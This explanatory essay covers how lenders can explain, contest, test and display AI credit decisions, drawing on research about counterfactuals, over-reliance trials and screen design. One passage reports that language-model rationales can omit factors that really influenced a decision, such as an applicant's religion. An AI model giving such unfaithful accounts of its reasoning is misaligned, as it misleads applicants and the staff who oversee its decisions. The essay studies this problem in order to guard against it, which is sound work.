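The rationale comes closest to being a complete letter, but it never mentions that a model was involved. The lender could add what is missing:

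"A computer model estimated your risk of default at 18%, and we decline applications at 12% or above. It used two facts from your credit record: a recent missed payment and high use of your available credit. If you had used less of your available credit, the estimate would have been 10%. Without the missed payment, it would have been 6%. Either change would have led us to approve your application. The estimate may be wrong if your record contains a mistake or leaves out something important. You can correct your record, tell us about your circumstances and ask a member of staff to review the decision."

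This letter combines the score, the reasons and the counterfactuals, and leaves out the attributions, which the applicant doesn't need. Whether it would satisfy a particular court or regulator is a legal question. Choosing what to include would be harder for a model with hundreds of inputs.

If a language model made the decision, the lender would have trouble writing such a letter. The model's rationale might cite the missed payment but not mention that the applicant's religion had also affected the outcome, as happened with some of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. A lender that copied the rationale into a notice would be giving reasons it had never checked, although the law requires the actual reasons.

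### Why common explanations rarely overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations can't by themselves help an applicant prove that a decision is wrong, even when she understands the decision, the explanations are accurate and her intuitions about lending are right. The theory behind the right to contest is that an explanation will give her this help.

The main example is a decision tree trained on the German Credit data. The tree rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant asking for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more improved the applicant's chances. Many people would expect to win an appeal with evidence like this.

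But the counterfactual shows only that the tree gave different decisions to two almost identical applications. If both deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, and it could be the approval at 1,382. The LIME result shows even less. If asking for more should never help, and LIME's simple model fits closely enough, some of the tree's probabilities near this case must be wrong, though they may not be wrong enough to change any decision.

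Freiesleben and colleagues make the same argument about Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision about similar cases. In their example, the conditions concerned the applicant's current account and a loan of more than 31 months, and the model predicted bad credit for all 83 training cases that met them. Someone might object that people with good savings deserve a loan even for that long. If that is right, the model has misjudged someone who meets the conditions and has good savings, but that may not be the person who is appealing.

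This part of the argument is less convincing if the person appealing has those savings. If the savings rule is correct and she meets it, the decision about her is wrong by the paper's definition. The paper's counterexample avoids this problem because it uses a person who doesn't meet the rule.

Almost every model makes errors somewhere. The tree in the lending example, which the researchers included to represent an overfitted model, classified about 68% of test cases correctly, while accepting everyone would have been correct in about 70%. It is easy to prove that such a model made a mistake in a case similar to a given applicant's, but this is weak evidence that it made one in hers.

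### Stronger grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear directly on the applicant's own case.

Wrong input data is the clearest case. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Once the record is corrected, the model gives the applicant a risk of 0.06, which is low enough for approval under the lender's own rule. To refuse her anyway, the lender would have to doubt the model it relies on for every other applicant. To find such errors, applicants need to see the data the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

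The second kind is evidence that the model did not use. The applicant may have missed the payment because her bank's direct-debit system failed, and she may have a letter from the bank to prove it. The score can be right for people with the same recorded facts but wrong for her once the lender knows about the letter. The lender has no model that includes bank letters, so an employee has to judge how much the letter should change the estimate, and the applicant has to argue her case.

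Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the models are the best possible for the evidence they use. As stated, the proof works only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose 100 applicants all have a risk of 0.10, so the lender approves them and 10 default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have no risk and 50 have a risk of 0.20. The lender now declines the riskier 50, of whom 40 would have repaid, so wrong decisions rise from 10 to 40. The lender's expected profit still rises, from 10,000 to 30,000, because defaults are so expensive. More evidence improves the lender's decisions by its own standard, but it can lead the lender to refuse more people who would have repaid.

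The third ground is predictive multiplicity, the disagreement among equally good models about one person. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision makers to report this disagreement for each affected person, using models drawn at random from the plausible ones and chosen without regard to that person's data. The disagreement seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it, because it doesn't show which models are right about the person.

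Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have rights to all this evidence under the GDPR. The case is strongest for wrong data, since Articles 15 and 16 let people get a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. The right to express a view supports submitting new evidence, though it doesn't guarantee that the lender will change its decision. For predictive multiplicity, the argument relies on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on a recital about reducing the risk of errors. Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires a controller to train extra models and report where their outputs differ. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that doing so could be costly, and that letting people query a model could expose trade secrets.

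### The case for counterfactuals

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also sceptical of single counterfactuals but find more use for them, partly because they require evidence strong enough to trigger a review of a decision rather than to overturn it. To trigger a review, the evidence need only show a serious possibility of error.

Counterfactuals help most in cases of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has good grounds to demand a review. He has those grounds even if race wasn't the main reason, or if one more year of experience would also have got him the interview. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an inadmissible characteristic, even if it isn't the smallest change that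 would have altered the outcome.

So the counterfactuals people need for an appeal are usually different from those that help them succeed next time. The loan applicant can use "with lower card use, we would have approved you" to plan her next application, but it gives her no reason to think the lender treated her unfairly. An employer or lender that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one. Disclosing them all is impractical, because characteristics can matter in combination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

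Counterfactuals are a poor way to find data errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her that a ratio below a certain figure would have led to approval, and she knew hers was already below it. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about a different factor. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler, and Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this.

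Huang and Grote propose letting affected people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could reveal private information or allow someone to reconstruct the model. Case workers would also cost money, and the paper does not settle how much cost is acceptable.

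Even with unlimited queries, an applicant could miss some discrimination. In the district example, changing her ethnicity would not change her score, because ethnicity isn't an input, and she might wrongly conclude that her ethnicity made no difference. Changing her district would reverse the decision, but she would need to know how the lender treats other people in the district to see why that matters.

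## Testing and displaying explanations in the deployer's setting

An applicant who asks for a review depends on an officer noticing what the model got wrong. To find out in advance whether its explanations help officers notice these errors, the lender has to check the explanations themselves and then run a trial with its own staff.

### The order of checks

The lender should check the score against its own past cases, then the attributions against the model, and then the rationale against both. The order matters because an error in one carries over into the next.

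Suppose the company that supplies the lender's credit records changes its software, and two in five of the missed payments it now reports are false. The applicant in the worked example has missed no payments, so her risk score should be 0.06, but the model receives a false report of a missed payment and returns 0.18. The attributions of +0.09 and +0.05 still add up to the difference from the reference. If the lender removes the missed payment and reruns the model, the score falls to 0.06, as expected. The rationale mentions both facts and gets every number right. Both explanations pass every test against the model, but the officer reads a clear, false statement that the applicant missed a payment.

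Past cases would reveal the fault. Among 1,000 borrowers who scored 0.10 because of a reported missed payment, the model predicts 100 defaults. If 400 of them actually have clean records and a default risk of 0.04, only about 76 of the 1,000 will default. Borrowers who scored 0.04 or 0.06 would default about as often as predicted, so the lender would suspect the missed-payment data rather than a change in the base rate.

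An explanation of a wrong output can be convincing. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a working group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists convened by the UK medicines regulator. One model the group examined was a neural network that predicted heart attacks from synthetic patient records. It classed one patient as high-risk with 97% confidence, and it was wrong. LIME's explanation listed the patient's age, weight and history of stroke, kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, all clinically valid reasons, so a doctor would have found nothing suspicious in it. The test results were more informative, because they showed that only 43% of the patients the network classed as high-risk had had a heart attack.

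If the score fails its check, the lender should fix the score before testing anything else, because the fix will also change the attributions and rationales. If a language model makes the decision itself, there may be no attributions to check, and the lender can use the cue test instead.

### A trial with the deployer's own staff

Explanations that pass all these checks may still lead staff to accept more errors. Two small studies of clinicians show why this is hard to measure.

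Alattal and colleagues also ran a pilot in which eight clinicians diagnosed ten patients, saw the network's predictions and explanations, and could then change their diagnoses. In five of six disagreements, the clinicians switched to the network's answer. Their accuracy improved overall, but they gave up a correct diagnosis of a high-risk patient whom the network had classed as low-risk. Only two of the ten predictions were wrong, and nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the pilot can't show how often explanations mislead clinicians.

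*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used more wrong predictions. Ten clinicians each saw ten predictions about whether a COVID-19 patient needed hospital care, five of which were wrong. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they accepted every right one. However, the right predictions always came first, which may have built trust. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable.

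A lender can avoid these problems by showing cases in random order and comparing several displays. Each officer would read a file, record a decision and her confidence in it, and then decide again after seeing one of the following:

| Group | What the officer sees before deciding again | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Case data alone | The same file | The effect of a second look |
| Score | The file and the score | What the score adds to a second look |
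| Attributions | The file, score and attributions | What the attributions add to the score |
| Rationale | The file, score, attributions and rationale | What the rationale adds to the rest |

Comparing officers' decisions before and after seeing the AI's shows who changed their mind and in which direction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the outcomes into four categories. An officer who is right when the AI is wrong can keep her decision (correct self-reliance) or abandon it (over-reliance). An officer who is wrong when the AI is right can accept the correction (correct AI reliance) or reject it (incorrect self-reliance). If her first decision already matches the AI's, her final decision doesn't show whether she relied on the AI.

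The trial should include right outputs, wrong outputs and out-of-distribution cases. For a lender, the wrong outputs should contain a fault that a loan officer could find. A loan turning out badly isn't enough to make an output wrong, because no officer can foresee which of 100 applicants with a 10% risk will default. The lender could take copies of old files and insert another customer's missed payment, or a bank's letter about a failed direct debit. Before the trial, experienced staff would agree on the right decision for each file.

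The lender should then run its real model and explanation software on the altered files. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 19 intensive-care doctors safe or unsafe treatment advice in a simulated hospital room. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could hardly have helped the doctors tell which it was.

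Tests of a display need separate results for out-of-distribution cases, such as an applicant who has just arrived from abroad. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) argues that typical experiments limit what people and AI can achieve together by omitting unfamiliar cases, on which the AI does worse. A display could help officers with ordinary applicants but mislead them about unusual ones, and a single average would not show this.

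The test should mainly measure officers' decisions, not their opinions of the display. In the eye-tracking study, doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704. There was no clear increase in how often they looked at the explanations, though the study was too small to rule out a difference. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to how much they looked at them. In the out-of-distribution experiments, interactive explanations made AI assistance seem more useful but improved performance little.

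Officers may also behave differently if their managers can see the results. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when a human-resources evaluator could see their reliance. The effect was equivalent to randomly overruling 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted. The lender should therefore give managers only group results, and tell officers this before the trial.

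### How many judgments the trial needs

Suppose officers who see the score and attributions catch 60% of wrong outputs, and the lender wants to know whether adding a rationale lowers this to 45%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of wrong-output judgments each group needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, at which a rationale with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of trials. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.4875/0.0225, or about 170 judgments per group and 680 across all four groups.

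If one in twenty outputs is wrong in normal use, and the trial has the same mix, each group would have to judge 3,400 cases to get 170 wrong ones. Making a third of the outputs wrong reduces this to 510. But officers who notice so many errors may become more suspicious than they are at work, so the trial would probably overstate how many errors they normally catch. This should affect comparisons between displays less, because every group sees the same mix.

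The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, but one officer's judgments are correlated because some officers are more sceptical than others. If each officer judges m wrong outputs and the correlation between her judgments is r, the lender should multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten wrong outputs per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 323 judgments, or 33 officers.

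Few lenders can assign 132 officers to a trial. A lender can use fewer if each officer tries every display on different files, in varying order, because the trial then partly compares each officer's decisions under one display with her own under another. The lender could also run a joint trial with other customers of the same provider. With only 40 independent judgments per group, a trial could reliably detect a fall from 60% to about 30%, but not a smaller one. A trial that small could find no significant difference even if the rationale were doing considerable harm.

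### What to show, and when

One way to limit over-reliance is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the combined results for identifying the ingredient:

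| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Answer first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People who had to answer first, click or wait accepted fewer wrong answers, but they still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they also made less use of the AI's right answers. The figures in the table imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Accepting fewer wrong answers could be worth that drop for a lender that loses over seven times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, if the wrong answers are recommendations to approve.

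The experiment found no significant difference between answering first, clicking and waiting, so it doesn't show that answering first is the best of the three. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which shows the danger of letting staff choose their favourite screen.

Later work suggests that answering first has limited benefit. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), 50 laypeople judged whether photographs showed skin cancer, then saw an AI's prediction and decided again. They abandoned a correct first answer in 46 of the 86 cases where the AI contradicted it. These participants had little expertise, since only 53% of their first answers were correct. In an exploratory analysis of the visual-puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that people were less likely to switch to the AI's answer if they had been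 confident in their own. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance to about 37%.

The order of information may matter even when nobody has to record an answer. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when shown before the reviews, and often didn't change their opinions when shown afterwards. Choosing a product is different from assessing a loan, but both results support letting the officer read the file first. If the lender does this in the trial but shows the output immediately in daily work, the trial will probably understate over-reliance.

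The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. Cao and colleagues compared four displays: no confidence figure, the model's raw confidence, a calibrated percentage, and the calibrated figure as a frequency. The frequency was the only display with which people were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the model was more confident. No display significantly reduced switching to wrong answers, but each had only 18 to 24 cases in which this could happen, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing confidence levels helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference.

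The frequency message Cao and colleagues used was also complicated. It said that in 100 similar samples, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. A lender could write a simpler sentence, such as "18 of 100 applicants with this score default", but it would have to test that wording itself.

An unusual case needs a separate warning outside the rationale, where a text generator can't omit it or tone it down. In one experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 800 people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. About half of them saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The lender could test its warning the same way, by showing it to half of its officers and comparing the two groups' decisions on out-of-distribution cases.

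Much of the evidence on how much detail to show concerns preferences. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 professionals, mostly cardiologists, about explanations of one patient's risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked a SHAP chart first, ahead of a table of counterfactuals and a short rule. Eight wanted a combination, and one suggested showing SHAP by default with the counterfactuals a click away. The interviews didn't test whether any of these displays would help clinicians catch a wrong prediction.

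Preferences also differed between groups. The clinicians in the UK working group found LIME's bar charts confusing and slow to read, although the data scientists had thought them simple. The German interviewees generally found SHAP's bars quick to read. One possible reason is that the German model had only seven inputs, compared with 22 for the UK model.

The interviews are more useful for finding misunderstandings. Six participants misread the rows of counterfactuals as measurements of the patient over time. Others pointed out that some suggested values were dangerous or that doctors couldn't change them directly. One worried that a table showing lower risk with higher haemoglobin might prompt an inappropriate transfusion. A lender should therefore label counterfactuals as separate runs of the model and leave out changes that make no sense.

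### The loan screen redesigned

The original screen showed a risk of 0.18, two contributions and a rationale. In the new version, the officer first reads the file and records whether she would approve the loan and how confident she is. She then sees this:

| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Unusual-case warning | None: the model's training data included many applicants with this combination of facts |
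| Score | 18% risk of default within 12 months |
| Local frequency | 35 of 200 test loans at this score defaulted (likely range 13% to 23%) |
| Threshold | The lender declines at 12% or above |
| Facts used | Recent missed payment; high card utilisation (select either to see the original record) |
| Without the missed payment | 6%: approve |
| Without high card utilisation | 10%: approve |
| Attributions, on request | Compared with an applicant with neither fact, whose risk is 4%: missed payment +9 percentage points, utilisation +5 |
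| Rationale | "The estimated risk is above our limit. The credit record shows a missed payment and high card use. The estimate would be below the limit without either one." |

The local frequency comes from the test loans suggested earlier, made to a random sample of applicants above the threshold. A lender that won't risk the losses on such loans should write "no local outcomes at this score" instead of using a figure from the provider's training data.

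The runs with one fact changed appear by default because they address the question officers and applicants are most likely to ask. The attributions appear only after a click because officers could mistake them for the results of these runs. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the list of runs would need to be shortened, perhaps to cover only a few facts that the applicant could correct or change.

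Every claim in the rationale links to the credit record, the lender's policy or a saved run of the model. If a text generator adds that the applicant is in financial difficulty, the software finds no source for the claim and removes it. With so few permitted claims, a template would work as well as a language model. A source can still be wrong, as with the payments falsely recorded as missed, so the officer needs the link to the original record.

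None of this shows that the new screen leads to better decisions. The lender should add a group that uses the new screen to the staff trial and compare it with the group that uses the old one. The two screens differ in several ways, so the trial would show which works better but not which change made the difference.

### What to log and when to retest

The log should let a reviewer reconstruct exactly what the officer saw and did. For each case, the lender should keep:

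- the inputs, their sources and the version of the scoring model
- the score, the threshold and any warning
- the attributions, with their reference, unit, software version and settings
- the rationale as displayed, the sources of its claims, and the text generator's version and prompt
- the officer's decisions before and after seeing the output, her confidence, and any details she opened
- the eventual outcome, if there is one

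The lender has to save the text of the rationale, because a language model may write a different one if it runs again. The lender should also limit who can see individual officers' decisions, for the same reason as in the trial.

Alattal and colleagues recommend ongoing monitoring after a medical system enters use. For a lender, what to retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to retest |
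|---|---|
| Scoring model | The score, then the attributions, then the rationale; repeat the staff trial if the model makes different kinds of errors |
| Population | The score and the unusual-case warning first; then the attributions, if their reference population has changed |
| Threshold | The approve and decline labels, and every rationale that mentions the limit |
| Explanation software | The attributions on a model with known answers and on saved cases; then the rationale |
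| Text generator or prompt | The rationale on saved cases; repeat the staff trial if the style or content changes noticeably |

To test a new text generator, the lender can rerun a fixed set of saved cases and check the rationales for false or untraceable claims. If it finds none in 200 rationales, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the standard rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, a lender that sends out 10,000 rationales a year would send about 150 with errors.

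Some changes happen without anyone telling the lender, as when the credit-record company began to report false missed payments. That fault would take at least a year to show up fully in twelve-month default rates. But if 32% of applicants normally have a missed payment on record, and two in five of those records are now false, the share of applicants with one would jump to about 53%. A lender that counted each input daily would see the jump within days, before most of the affected applicants had received a decision.
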